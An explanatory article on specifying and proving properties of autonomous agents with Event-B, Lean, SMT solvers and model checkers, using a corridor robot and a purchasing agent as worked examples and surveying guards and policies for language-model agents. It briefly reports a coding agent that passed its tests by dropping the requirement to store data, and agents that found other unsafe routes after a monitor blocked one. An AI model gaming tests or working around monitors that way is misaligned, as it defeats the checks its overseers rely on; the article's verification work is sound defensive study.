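# Proof obligations for autonomous agents: specifying behaviour and proving it with proof assistants

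## Proof obligations and what they can show about an agent

A proof obligation is a statement that must be proved before a design counts as meeting its specification, which states in a formal language what the system must do or must never do. Engineers "discharge" an obligation by proving it, either by machine or by written argument, and some call it a verification condition. They developed the technique for ordinary programs and train controls, and researchers now apply it to autonomous agents, which choose their own actions.

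Most proof obligations are small, but a large project has many. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020), in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, count 23,000 for the software of a typical automatic train pilot. *pyeb* (2025), which describes a Python tool for the modelling method Event-B, gives the example of a design that requires a relation r to be a function, meaning that each input has at most one output. Every step that changes r then creates an obligation to prove that r is still a function.

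### States, steps and surroundings

For the purpose of a proof, an agent is a system with a state, a set of steps that change the state, and surroundings that it does not control. Consider a robot that carries parcels along a corridor from a charging dock. Two whole numbers describe its state: b, the charge left in its battery, and d, its distance from the dock in metres. Moving one metre costs one unit of charge. The robot starts at the dock with a full battery, so b = C and d = 0, where C is the battery's capacity. It can take three steps:

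- Out: if b ≥ d + 2, the robot moves one metre away from the dock, so b falls by 1 and d rises by 1.
- Back: if b ≥ 1 and d ≥ 1, the robot moves one metre towards the dock, so b and d both fall by 1.
- Charge: if d = 0, b returns to C.

These lines are a model, a simplified mathematical description of the agent and its surroundings. A named step such as Out is an event, and the condition after "if" is its guard. Programmers often describe an action by a precondition, which must hold before it, and a postcondition, which it must make true. The precondition of Charge is that the robot is at the dock, and the postcondition is that the battery is full.

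The computer scientist Leslie Lamport describes algorithms in much the same way. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), he describes an algorithm as a set of states, a set of initial states, a relation giving the possible next states, and a formula for the steps that must eventually happen. Specification languages differ widely in notation, but many of them describe something with a similar structure.

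The corridor model leaves out wheels, motors and corners. Engineers add such detail by refinement, in which they write a more detailed model and prove that it allows no behaviour the abstract model forbids.

### Safety and liveness

An invariant is a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. In the corridor model, "the charge never exceeds C" is an invariant. Invariants are one kind of safety property. Safety properties require that something bad never happens, such as the robot running out of charge away from the dock. Liveness properties require that something good eventually happens, such as the robot returning to the dock after leaving it.

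Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, introduced the two ideas informally, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, settled the definition of liveness. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the system stops, and a property as a set of runs. The definitions are then:

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
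- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that puts the whole run in P.

The first example is a safety property because a flat battery halfway down the corridor violates it at an identifiable moment, and the violation can't be undone. The second is a liveness property because an agent that has wandered for any finite time could still return later. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a specifier who has dealt with both kinds has in principle left nothing out.

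In practice, safety properties matter most. A guarantee that something will "eventually" happen is weak, and *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) points out that a deadline is a safety property. If a robot must return within ten minutes, a violation can be detected as soon as that time has passed. But a system that does nothing satisfies every safety specification of this kind, provided it starts in an acceptable state. For example, a robot that stays in its dock will never run out of battery in the corridor, but it won't deliver any parcels.

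### Why a proof over steps covers every run

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) calculated how long it would take to exhaustively test a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. At some tens of microseconds each, the 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its working life, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so all of them have to be right. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none are left, and that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use the internal structure of the mechanism.

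An agent is worse off than the multiplier, because its runs have no fixed length. The corridor robot can go out and back forever, in endlessly many patterns, and the model does not even fix the size of the battery. Yet a few lines of arithmetic show that it never strands itself. Take the condition b ≥ d, that the robot always has enough charge to get home:

- At the start, b = C and d = 0, and C ≥ 0.
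- Out: the guard gives b ≥ d + 2, so b − 1 ≥ d + 1.
- Back: if b ≥ d, then b − 1 ≥ d − 1.
- Charge: afterwards b = C and d = 0, as at the start.
- If b ≥ d and the battery is empty, then d = 0, so the robot is at the dock.

Each line is a proof obligation. Together they cover runs of every length, for every battery. If some run reached a state with b < d, there would be a first such state. It could not be the initial state, so a step must have led to it from a state where b ≥ d. The middle three lines rule out any such step. This is mathematical induction on the agent's steps instead of the counting numbers.

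Event-B puts the same test in general form. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) states it for each event, and with constants and parameters left out it reads

I(v) ∧ G(v) ∧ BA(v, v′) ⇒ I(v′).

Here v is the state before the event and v′ is the state after it. I is the invariant, G is the guard, and BA is the relation that the event brings about between the two states.

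A condition that passes this test, and holds at the start, is an inductive invariant. Many true invariants fail the test. "The battery is never empty away from the dock" holds in every reachable state of the corridor model, but it fails because of the state b = 1, d = 2. The robot is not yet stranded there, but one step back towards the dock leaves it stranded with b = 0 and d = 1. The robot can never reach b = 1, d = 2, but the test still covers that state because it assumes only that the condition held before the step. The stronger condition b ≥ d excludes it. Finding such a stronger condition is often the hard part of a proof, and much of the understanding comes from doing so. For Lamport, knowing why an algorithm is correct means knowing its inductive invariant.

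Liveness needs a different argument. According to *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), the usual one uses a progress function, a number that keeps dropping and guarantees the good outcome once it reaches zero. For the robot, that number is the charge b. Every step away from the dock uses one unit, and when b reaches zero, the invariant b ≥ d means that d must be zero too. The robot is therefore home within C steps of leaving, assuming it keeps taking steps.

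### A short history

Robert Floyd showed in 1967 how to prove a program correct by attaching a formula to each arrow of its flowchart, and Tony Hoare recast the method in 1969 to follow the structure of the program text. In 1977 Lamport extended Floyd's approach to programs with several processes running at once, and Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic, a logic of "always" and "eventually", into computer science. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020) recounts that Jean-Raymond Abrial laid the groundwork for the specification language Z and then created the B-Method. Engineers using B prove software correct while they build it. The driverless Paris metro line 14 opened in October 1998 running 86,000 lines of code translated from B models. Lecomte and colleagues, who work for the company behind the main B tool, report that no bug has been found in that code since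 the proof was finished. From the mid-1990s, Event-B extended the method from software to whole systems, including equipment and operating procedures. Much current work uses Lean, a programming language in which people and programs also write machine-checked proofs. The current version, Lean 4, dates from 2021, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes it as the focal point of AI-driven proof. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that AI coding agents working in parallel moved a verified C compiler into Lean in six weeks.

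### Proof assistants, SMT solvers and model checkers

Three sorts of software help to discharge obligations, and they differ in what a user has to take on trust.

| Tool | Takes in | Returns | Asks the user to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant (Lean, Isabelle, Rocq, PVS) | Definitions, a statement, and a proof written by a person or a program | Acceptance, or the point where the proof fails | The code that checks proofs, which in some systems is a small kernel |
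| SMT solver (Z3) | A formula in logic and arithmetic | "Always true", a counterexample, or no answer | The whole solver, unless another program checks its reasoning |
| Model checker (ProB) | A model and a property, often with limits on the size of the model | "No violation found", or a sequence of steps that ends in one | The checker, and the limits somebody set |

A counterexample is a concrete state, or sequence of steps, that makes a statement false. Given the obligation for Back with the weak condition "never stranded", an SMT solver could return b = 1, d = 2. But it handles each obligation separately and doesn't check the inductive argument that joins them. A model checker needs no inductive invariant. With C = 100, the corridor robot has 1,326 reachable states, and a model checker can quickly visit them all, but the result doesn't cover C = 101. In a proof assistant, one can state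 the result for every C and have the machine check the induction as well, but one has to write the proof.

The team behind seL4, the verified core of an operating system, used Isabelle to prove its properties down to the C code. To extend the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, it also used automatic solvers, including Z3. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says that Z3 does not give the same level of assurance as Isabelle, which minimises the code that users must trust. Even a proof assistant's kernel can have faults. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that Lean had a soundness bug in 2026, the kind of flaw that can let a false statement pass as proved. The seL4 team considers such a mistake unlikely and advises anyone worried about a proof to examine its assumptions first.

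### What a discharged obligation establishes

The proof shows that the property holds if the model and its assumptions are right. Suppose a person steps in front of the corridor robot and it waits, using one unit of charge without moving. If this happens when b = 5 and d = 5, the robot has four units left for five metres and will not get home. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover this case because the model assumes an empty corridor.

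If the delay is added to the model as a fourth event, its proof obligation fails, because b ≥ d does not imply b − 1 ≥ d. The designer cannot fix this with a guard on the new event, since the robot does not decide where people stand. The designer has to assume something about the surroundings, for instance that at most m delays occur on any trip. If r is the number of delays still possible, the robot can maintain b ≥ d + r by setting out with at least m units and turning back earlier. The proof then succeeds, and the claim now depends on m. Observation is needed to find out whether people in that building really delay a robot no more than m times per trip.

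The seL4 developers have written down such conditions. They assume that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct (on ARM processors), that some 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the system in a proper initial state, and that the hardware works as they describe it. Devices that write directly to memory must be absent or well behaved. Their proof that secrets do not leak does not cover leaks through timing. Assumptions like these, together with the proof checker, make up the trusted base, which is everything that the proof does not establish but that must be right for it to hold of the real system. The same limit applies to railways, where Lecomte and colleagues note that software developed with B cannot reach the top safety level on its own because the safety argument must also cover the ways the hardware can fail.

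The property may also be the wrong one. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, and the result passed its tests. A proof would have caught this only if somebody had specified that stored data can be read back. Lorica's example of a well-chosen property is that lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean, recovers the original file when it decompresses a compressed one, for any contents and any compression setting. A specification or proof can also be vacuous, succeeding without constraining the system. If a typing error gave Out a guard that is never true, the obligation for Out would be trivial to prove and the robot would never move.

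### Three kinds of agent

How much of an agent can be modelled depends on how it makes its choices. Some agents are programs built from explicit beliefs, goals and plans. One plan might be to go to the shop if the goal is to eat and the agent believes it has money but no food. Because the reasons for each choice are part of the program, a proof obligation can be about the choice itself, for example that the agent never picks an action it believes to be unsafe. Such a proof does not rule out harm caused by a false belief.

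Models of robots and vehicles also include physics. Speeds and distances change continuously, sensors have errors, and other road users act independently, so these models need more assumptions like the limit m. One example is the Event-B model of a safety architecture for a responsibility-aware vehicle.

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses the actions, usually by calling software tools. The model has no readable list of plans to reason about, so proof obligations tend to concern the software and workflow around it. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) attaches a precondition and a postcondition to each stage of an agent's task, such as reproducing a reported software fault or verifying the fix, much as Hoare did for program statements. *Lean4Agent* (2026) uses Lean to check that the conditions of successive stages fit together. A language model derives these conditions from the instructions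 for each step, and Lean's guarantee does not cover that derivation. If the language model misreads an instruction, Lean can accept a workflow that does not do what its author asked.

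## Choosing what to model and which language to write it in

An agent usually has several layers, and a proof can be about any of them. In a hospital robot that carries medicines, for example, a program decides which delivery to make next. Each delivery follows a workflow, in which a pharmacist checks the order before anything leaves the store. Unlocking a drawer is a single action, and driving down a corridor is physical motion. Whoever writes the specification has to choose which of these layers to model, because everything outside the model becomes an assumption.

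| Part modelled | A claim one could prove | What else must hold for the robot to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making program | The robot never chooses a route it believes to be blocked | Its beliefs are true, and the lower layers carry out its choices |
| Workflow | Every path to "dispatch" passes through the pharmacist's check | Each stage does its job, and the agent cannot leave the workflow |
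| Individual action | The drawer never unlocks without a valid badge scan | Every unlocking goes through the check, and the badge records are right |
| Physical motion | The robot stops before it reaches an obstacle | The equations fit the real robot, and sensor errors and other people's speeds stay within stated limits |

### Verifying choices and leaving beliefs to other methods

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, divide a system into three layers and reserve formal verification for the top one, an agent program that makes the high-level choices. The bottom layer is the hardware, which they would test in real environments. The middle layer is continuous control, such as an autopilot, which engineers analyse mathematically and in simulation. A model checker can search through the agent's possible choices because the agent seldom needs exact sensor readings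 and instead reacts to yes-or-no alerts, such as whether fuel has dropped below some level.

Their agents are the kind built from explicit beliefs, goals and plans, where a belief is just a stored statement. The central requirement is

B(φ ⇒ ◊bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ

where B means "the agent believes", ◊ means "at some future moment" and I means "the agent intends". An agent that meets it never intends a goal φ if it believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad.

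One of their examples is a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. They verify that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it also believes either that it has found a human or that the area is empty. The model checker feeds the program every combination of perceptions it could receive, so the result holds whatever the sensors report. But if the sensors miss a survivor under rubble, the robot will leave and still meet its specification. A proof that the robot finds the survivor or that the area really is empty has to assume that the sensors detect people accurately and that the motors work.

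Fisher and colleagues give two reasons for verifying the agent's choices and not their effects. The first is that no model of the real world is exact, so nobody can be certain what an action will do. The second is that people already judge each other by their choices. People who argue that an aircraft is safe usually have to assume that the pilot will try to keep it safe, but they can inspect an agent's choices.

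However, if a program never stores the belief that a route is dangerous, it can take any route without violating the formula. A proof about choices therefore needs a separate account of how accurate the beliefs are, which the three authors treat as the other half of the analysis. They add results from other methods as premises. For a satellite, control engineers might prove that a certain manoeuvre always returns it to its path, and the proof about the agent can then use that fact. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, adds that such checks assume working sensors, and recommends also monitoring the running system.

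### Agents whose reasons are hidden

All this requires a program whose beliefs and intentions people can read. Luckcuck would leave executive decisions to such programs and pair any machine-learning component with a governor, which stops bad outputs before they reach the rest of the system. Nobody can read a language-model agent's reasons for a decision in this way, so the formal model has to cover the workflow or the individual action instead.

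Workflows defined in advance are easy to check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes AgentProof, a tool that extracts workflow graphs from four agent frameworks. It takes less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Of the 18 workflows it examined, 55% failed a policy about human sign-off. But most agents in realistic use plan as they go, so there is no complete graph to examine.

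Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, set the boundary of their model at the tool call. Their software checks each call against a policy before it runs, and they prove that it lets through only calls that the policy allows, however the language model arrived at them. For this to protect the real environment, the records that the software consults must match the environment's actual state, and every consequential call must pass through the software. The proof does not establish that the task as a whole ends well. Dantas and colleagues report a study in which agents found other unsafe routes after a monitor had blocked the first one.

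For a rule about payments, the payment tool is usually the best place for the boundary. If money can leave the account only through that tool, the proof needs no model of the agent's reasoning and few assumptions about anything else.

### What the languages offer

What the model includes largely determines which language to use. Continuous motion calls for a logic that includes differential equations. A programming language with annotations is the natural choice for proving properties of code that will run. Event-B and TLA+ suit designs that consist of states and steps, like the corridor robot's. General-purpose proof assistants can express nearly all of this, but they take more work.

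| Language | What it expresses well | How much is automatic | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-B | States, events and refinement, in set theory | The tool generates the obligations and tries automatic provers first | The obligation generator and the provers, some of them external |
| TLA+ | Steps of concurrent systems, with safety and liveness | A model checker runs unaided on small instances; proofs need a person to set out the steps | The model checker, or the proof manager and the provers behind it |
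| PVS | Mathematics with very precise types, such as "non-zero number" | The type checker generates obligations; built-in procedures discharge many | The whole prover |
| Isabelle/HOL | General mathematics and models of programs | A tool called Sledgehammer searches for proofs | A small kernel |
| Lean 4 | General mathematics, and programs that run | Tactics handle routine steps; a person or an AI system writes the rest | A small kernel, plus the compiler if a proof relies on compiled code |
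| Differential dynamic logic | Discrete choices mixed with continuous motion | The prover performs many steps and a person guides the others | A small core and an external solver for arithmetic on real numbers |
| Dafny, SPARK | Programs with preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants | SMT solvers discharge most conditions; the programmer adds hints | The condition generator, the solvers and the compiler |

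TLA+ is a language that Lamport designed, and SPARK is a subset of the programming language Ada. Researchers have used differential dynamic logic to prove that a ground rover keeps its distance from obstacles.

An Event-B model has a static part, with constants and the assumptions about them, and a dynamic part called a machine, with variables, invariants and events. *Proof Hints for Event-B* (Hoang, 2012) describes how the Event-B tool Rodin derives proof obligations from the model and passes them to automatic provers. A person simplifies each remaining obligation by hand, then calls a trusted external prover to finish it. These manual proofs are hard to maintain because a change to the model often invalidates them. If the design is likely to change a lot, a model that the automatic provers can handle is therefore a better choice, even if it is less elegant.

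In general, the more a tool does by itself, the more of it the user has to trust. *VeriBase* (2026) contrasts tools such as Dafny, which depend heavily on SMT solvers, with Lean, whose kernel checks the finished proof. The rest of Lean can be as complicated as its developers like, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof that a faulty tactic produces. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) adds that independently written checkers can recheck the same proof.

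*From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026), a paper on cryptographic hardware, uses Lean to prove a property for every q greater than zero. Two SMT solvers had previously checked it only for q = 5, and that result depended on both solvers, each hundreds of thousands of lines long. Most of the Lean proofs depend only on the kernel, but one instance also depends on Lean's native compiler. It is therefore worth checking whether a result described as "proved in Lean" relies on running compiled code.

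The extra assurance takes more effort. SMT solvers work in first-order logic, which does not in general allow quantifying over functions or sets, and this restriction helps make them highly automatic. But when a solver fails, it may give little indication of why. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) prefers Lean partly because Lean displays the remaining goal and the available facts at every step. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark in which language models write verified versions of classical algorithms, found the best results in Dafny. It attributes these results partly to conveniences such as unbounded integers and automatic memory management, so not all of Dafny's lead comes from its solver.

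Users can also combine the two. According to *Automating Bitvector and Finite Field Equivalence Proofs in Lean* (2026), they can send an obligation from Lean to an SMT solver and rebuild the solver's reasoning as a proof for the kernel to check, or they can write similar decision procedures inside Lean, which may be slower. Both methods provide some of the solver's automation without requiring users to trust the solver.

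### One rule written three ways

Suppose a purchasing agent handles payment requests, and the rule is "no payment without earlier approval". In the style of Event-B, the model has two sets of requests, *approved* and *paid*, and the rule becomes a state invariant:

paid ⊆ approved

Every paid request must also be approved. Because this must hold after every step, a payment made before approval would violate the requirement immediately, even if approval followed.

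Past-time temporal logic describes the history of events. At every moment, and for every request r:

pay(r) ⇒ ONCE approve(r)

ONCE means that something was true at some point in the past. This form doesn't require a set of approved requests, but checking it requires a record of past events.

In Lean, the rule can be a precondition of the payment function:

```
abbrev Request := Nat

structure State where
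  approved : Request → Prop
  paid     : Request → Prop

def pay (s : State) (r : Request) (_h : s.approved r) : State :=
  { s with paid := fun q => q = r ∨ s.paid q }
```

The argument `_h` is a proof that request r is approved in state s. Lean rejects any program that calls `pay` without supplying this proof. A program can obtain the proof by testing whether r is approved in s, then call `pay` if the test succeeds.

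The three versions differ once a manager can withdraw an approval. If the withdrawal comes after the payment, removing r from *approved* violates the invariant even though nobody has broken the rule. The temporal formula still holds because the approval did happen. If the withdrawal comes before the payment, the invariant and the precondition both rule the payment out, but the temporal formula allows it because ONCE covers the whole past. The precondition gives the sensible answer in both cases, but it constrains only the code that calls `pay`. Some other function could still change the *paid* field directly.

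Each version can be repaired. The invariant could refer to a permanent record of approvals, if withdrawals do not matter, or the model could forbid withdrawal after payment. The temporal formula could use another operator:

pay(r) ⇒ (¬withdraw(r)) SINCE approve(r)

This requires that nobody has withdrawn the approval since it was given. In *Reelay* (2026), a tool for monitoring such formulas, ONCE includes the present moment, so a single step that both approved and paid a request would satisfy the original formula. PREVIOUS ONCE approve(r) requires a strictly earlier approval, because PREVIOUS refers to the moment before.

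All three original versions also let the agent pay the same request twice. A temporal formula can make each approval good for one payment only:

pay(r) ⇒ PREVIOUS (¬pay(r) SINCE approve(r))

Rules can also include time limits. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) attaches the window [0, 24] to ONCE to flag any export of data that had no consent in the preceding 24 hours. *SoK* (2026) points out that basic past-time logic cannot aggregate numbers, so a limit on an error rate over a rolling window needs a richer logic. For a monthly spending limit, which raises the same difficulty, it is simpler to keep a running total in the state and use an invariant requiring that total to stay below the limit.

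A specification can combine several forms. Sankar and colleagues write their policies in Lean, using the temporal operators PREVIOUS, ONCE and SINCE alongside ordinary conditions on the present state. The conditions are Lean definitions, so the theorems are about the same code that runs.

### When a model checker is the better tool

A model checker is often the better tool while a design is still changing, because designers don't have to find an inductive invariant first and can follow each counterexample step by step. Luckcuck notes that the idea of checking every state is easier to explain to people without a mathematical background than a theorem prover's result.

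Model checking suits problems where the number of states is small and the danger is an unexpected order of events. For example, robots built on ROS, a common middleware, run programs that send each other messages. One team that Luckcuck describes modelled only how fast each program publishes messages and how large the buffers are, and used a model checker to show that the buffers never overflow. A model checker may also be enough for an agent that chooses between a handful of plans in response to yes-or-no alerts.

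Model checking gets harder as the number of states grows. If each payment request is waiting, approved or paid, ten requests give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations and twenty give about 3.5 billion. Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems for language-model agents can handle 5 to 30 actions, and they found no study that model-checked plans with hundreds. A proof is worth the effort when the result has to cover any number of requests, or quantities such as speed that vary continuously. Even then, it makes sense to run a model checker on two or three requests first, because mistakes are much easier to find that way than in the middle of a proof.

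### From ordinary language to formulas

Requirements normally start as sentences, and translating them into formulas can easily lose part of their meaning. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formalises a shop's rule that a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formula accepts a payment method if it matches the original or if its identifier contains the text "gift_card". Taken alone, that would allow a refund to somebody else's gift card. The policy that Sankar and colleagues wrote for a similar shop requires the card to be on the customer's account, and in their example this helps to stop a transaction involving an attacker's card. Another formula by Kamath and colleagues is too strict as printed. The shop lets customers identify themselves by email address or by name and ZIP code, but the formula mentions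 only the email lookup.

Language models can now produce such formulas from text, but the formulas may be wrong. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the whole field, citing as their main evidence a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language were semantically correct. They warn that checking a plan against a wrong specification gives false assurance.

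Those figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). The planning language is PDDL. A PDDL domain file lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and a problem file gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. The benchmark has 145,918 pairs, each with a text and a problem file, from three simple domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. The software checks a translation by turning it and the reference answer into graphs, filling in the facts that the goal implies, and testing whether the graphs match.

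GPT-4o, given no examples, wrote files that a parser could read in 96.1% of cases and a planner could solve in 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The 34.2% figure is for Gemma 2 27B, a small open model, after additional training on the task. The other models tested were o1-mini and two smaller versions of Gemma 2. A common error was adding object types that the domain did not have.

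All of these models are old, and newer ones do far better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, ran about 60 Planetarium problems through a process in which a model could revise its translation up to twice. These are the shares of final translations that were semantically correct:

| Model | No example given | One example given |
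|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 27% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 98% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

The problems in this experiment were smaller than most of Planetarium's. They averaged about 18 facts each across the semantically checked sets, whereas fewer than 3% of the problems in the full benchmark have 20 facts or fewer. But small size alone does not explain the scores, because GPT-4.1 mini did about as badly on these problems as GPT-4o had on the original test. The survey's range therefore no longer describes what current models can do on this task.

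The task is also narrower than writing a safety specification. The models received the domain file, with all its preconditions and effects, and had only to fill in a starting state and a goal from text that a program had generated from templates. They did not have to formalise a rule like "no payment without earlier approval". *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) offers some evidence from messier language. It gave six models the informal goals of video game testers, and all six were right more than 92% of the time, but they translated only goals.

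When Rosa and colleagues moved to a version of PDDL with time and numbers, the files still ran, but few matched the reference. GPT-5.5 matched it in 7% to 13% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 22% to 25%. A file can fail this stricter test and still be a fair reading of the text, so the true error rate is unknown.

Without a reference answer, a person or a program has to judge whether the translation is faithful. Rosa and colleagues used a language model as a critic, then checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. In the other 11, the critic had accepted three unfaithful translations and rejected eight faithful ones. The critic in their main experiments was GPT-4.1 mini. A stronger model might do better, but they did not measure that.

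### Turning agent instructions into Cedar policies

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, apply the same idea of a generator and a critic to rules for agents. The output is a set of policies in Cedar, an authorisation language from Amazon Web Services in which each rule permits or forbids a kind of request. The process has four steps:

1. A program reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and produces a schema, which lists the entities and actions that a policy may mention.
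2. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, drafts policies from the schema, the agent's instructions and any policy documents.
3. A "hard critic", which is ordinary software, checks the syntax and the fit with the schema. It also looks for rules that contradict each other and for vacuous ones. Errors go back to the generator, up to three times.
4. A "soft critic", made of two calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the policies match the meaning of the original text.

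Once the policies pass, a separate deterministic engine enforces them, and an attacker cannot get around a rule with persuasive text. But "formally verified" here means that the policies are well formed and consistent, and only the soft critic, a language model, checks whether they match the document they came from.

Mondl and colleagues tested the process on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that use medical records. Other researchers had written an 88-rule policy for it and coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues translated the whole policy and replayed recorded runs against the translation. Their policies blocked 30% to 58% of the runs on ordinary tasks, depending on the agent's set-up, and 72% to 86% of the runs on tasks designed to provoke violations. They blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

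The paper presents this as broader coverage than the hand-written rules, and it probably is. But those last figures include the ordinary tasks. In one set-up, the policies stopped all 89 ordinary runs that attempted a change. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, required the agent to get confirmation before writing to a record and to restate which patient it concerned. The runs were recordings, so no agent could respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation and trying again. A policy that forbade every change would have scored 100% on this measure. The paper states that it measured coverage, not usefulness, and warns that developers switch off protections that get in the way too often.

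The comparison also includes rules from outside the policy text. To match the hand-coded version, Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed extra constraints from that version's program code. Of the 29 blocking rules that fired at least once, 15 came from the policy document and 14 from the code.

Sankar and colleagues also let software draft their rules from written policies, but they reviewed and corrected every rule by hand before using it. This was feasible because there were only 45 rules, in 583 lines of Lean. Two of the corrected rules are still stricter than the written policy, and in testing those two alone accounted for 164 of the 1,702 blocked calls.

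Cedar also keeps no record of earlier requests, so a Cedar policy cannot by itself check that the purchasing agent got approval before paying. The surrounding software would have to record each approval and pass it to Cedar with the payment request. The rule then becomes a precondition on the current state, and it is only as reliable as the program that keeps the record.

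## Deriving the obligations, with a purchasing agent as the example

Suppose a purchasing agent has a budget of 100 units. It reserves money when it places an order, and spends it when the shop confirms. Two whole numbers describe its state: s, the amount spent, and r, the amount reserved. Both are 0 at the start. The agent has three events:

- Reserve(a): if a > 0 and s + r + a ≤ 100, r rises by a.
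- Confirm(a, f): if 0 < a ≤ r and 0 ≤ f ≤ 5, s rises by a + f and r falls by a.
- Cancel(a): if 0 < a ≤ r, r falls by a.

The values in brackets are parameters, which can differ each time the event happens. Here a is the price and f is a fee that the shop adds when it confirms. The designer wants three invariants:

1. s ≤ 100
2. r ≥ 0
3. s + r ≤ 100

Once a model is in this form, deriving its obligations is mechanical. *Reference Card* (Abrial and Hoang, 2008) gives a rule for each kind of Event-B obligation. An obligation has the form H ⊢ Q, which means the goal Q must follow from the hypotheses H.

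### Invariant preservation

With parameters added, the rule for preserving an invariant is

I(v), G(x, v), BA(x, v, v′) ⊢ i(v′)

As before, v and v′ are the states before and after the event, I stands for all the invariants, G is the guard, and BA is the event's effect. The new letters are x, the parameters, and i, the one invariant that must still hold afterwards. The rule again omits constants. For initialisation, it also drops I(v), because there is no earlier state in which the invariants could have held.

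Each pair of an event and an invariant gives one obligation. Counting the start as an event, the agent has 4 × 3 = 12. To write out a goal, one replaces each variable in the invariant by its new value. For Confirm and invariant 3, that gives (s + a + f) + (r − a) ≤ 100, which simplifies to s + r + f ≤ 100. These are all 12 goals:

| Event | Invariant 1 | Invariant 2 | Invariant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
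| Start | 0 ≤ 100 | 0 ≥ 0 | 0 + 0 ≤ 100 |
| Reserve | s ≤ 100 | r + a ≥ 0 | s + r + a ≤ 100 |
| Confirm | s + a + f ≤ 100: **fails** | r − a ≥ 0 | s + r + f ≤ 100: **fails** |
| Cancel | s ≤ 100 | r − a ≥ 0 | s + r − a ≤ 100 |

Ten of these follow directly from the invariants and the guards. The other two, both for Confirm, fail. Its hypotheses give s + a ≤ s + r ≤ 100, but they don't guarantee that s + a + f ≤ 100. If s = 60 and r = 40, then Confirm(40, 2) makes s = 102 and r = 0, which violates both invariants. The agent can reach s = 60 and r = 40 by reserving 60, confirming it with no fee, and then reserving 40.

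The agent never reserves money for fees. Testing could easily miss this flaw, because the budget is only at risk when s + r is above 95.

Models written by AI systems can have similar gaps. In *Event-B Agent*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 for an Event-B model of a search for a function's smallest value. The event that ends the search had no guard on the current candidate, so the search could stop at any value. That event therefore did not preserve the invariant, which required the final candidate to be the minimum. The 27 systems in their evaluation averaged 182 obligations each, so writing them out by hand, as in the table, is not practical for most real models.

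### Hoare triples and weakest preconditions

Programmers may know the same rule in another form. A Hoare triple {P} S {Q} means that if P holds before the program S runs, then Q holds when it finishes. Invariant preservation is the triple

{I ∧ G} S {I}

where S is the event's action. The weakest precondition of Q, written [S]Q, describes all the states from which S is certain to end with Q true. If S always finishes, the triple {P} S {Q} holds exactly when P ⇒ [S]Q. Bert, Potet and Stouls (2010), in *GeneSyst*, accordingly write the obligations as [Init]I for the start and I ⇒ [E]I for each event E, with the guard as part of E. For a plain assignment, [S]Q is just Q with the new values substituted, so the goals in the table are weakest preconditions.

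The calculation is useful even when the proof fails, because it gives the weakest condition that must hold beforehand. For Confirm and invariant 3, that condition is s + r + f ≤ 100. Hoang observes that failed proofs often indicate a guard that is too weak or a missing invariant. If the designer adds s + r + f ≤ 100 to the guard of Confirm, all 12 obligations hold.

Adding the new guard would still be a bad repair, because the shop sets the fee. With s = 60, r = 40 and a fee of 2, the guard prevents Confirm(40, 2) in the model, but the shop may already have taken the money. At best, the agent has to cancel an order for which it had reserved the full price.

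The example also shows how a guard differs from a precondition. Boström, Degerlund and colleagues (2011), in *Concurrent Scheduling of Event-B Models*, define both as operations on sets of states, and in the notation above the difference is

- guard: G ⇒ [S]I
- precondition: G ∧ [S]I

An Event-B event cannot happen while its guard is false, but a program can be run while its precondition is false and may then do anything, so the caller has to make sure that the precondition holds. For the Event-B proof to apply to the code, a programmer who turns Confirm into a function therefore has to test the guard inside the function or prove that every caller calls it only when the guard is true.

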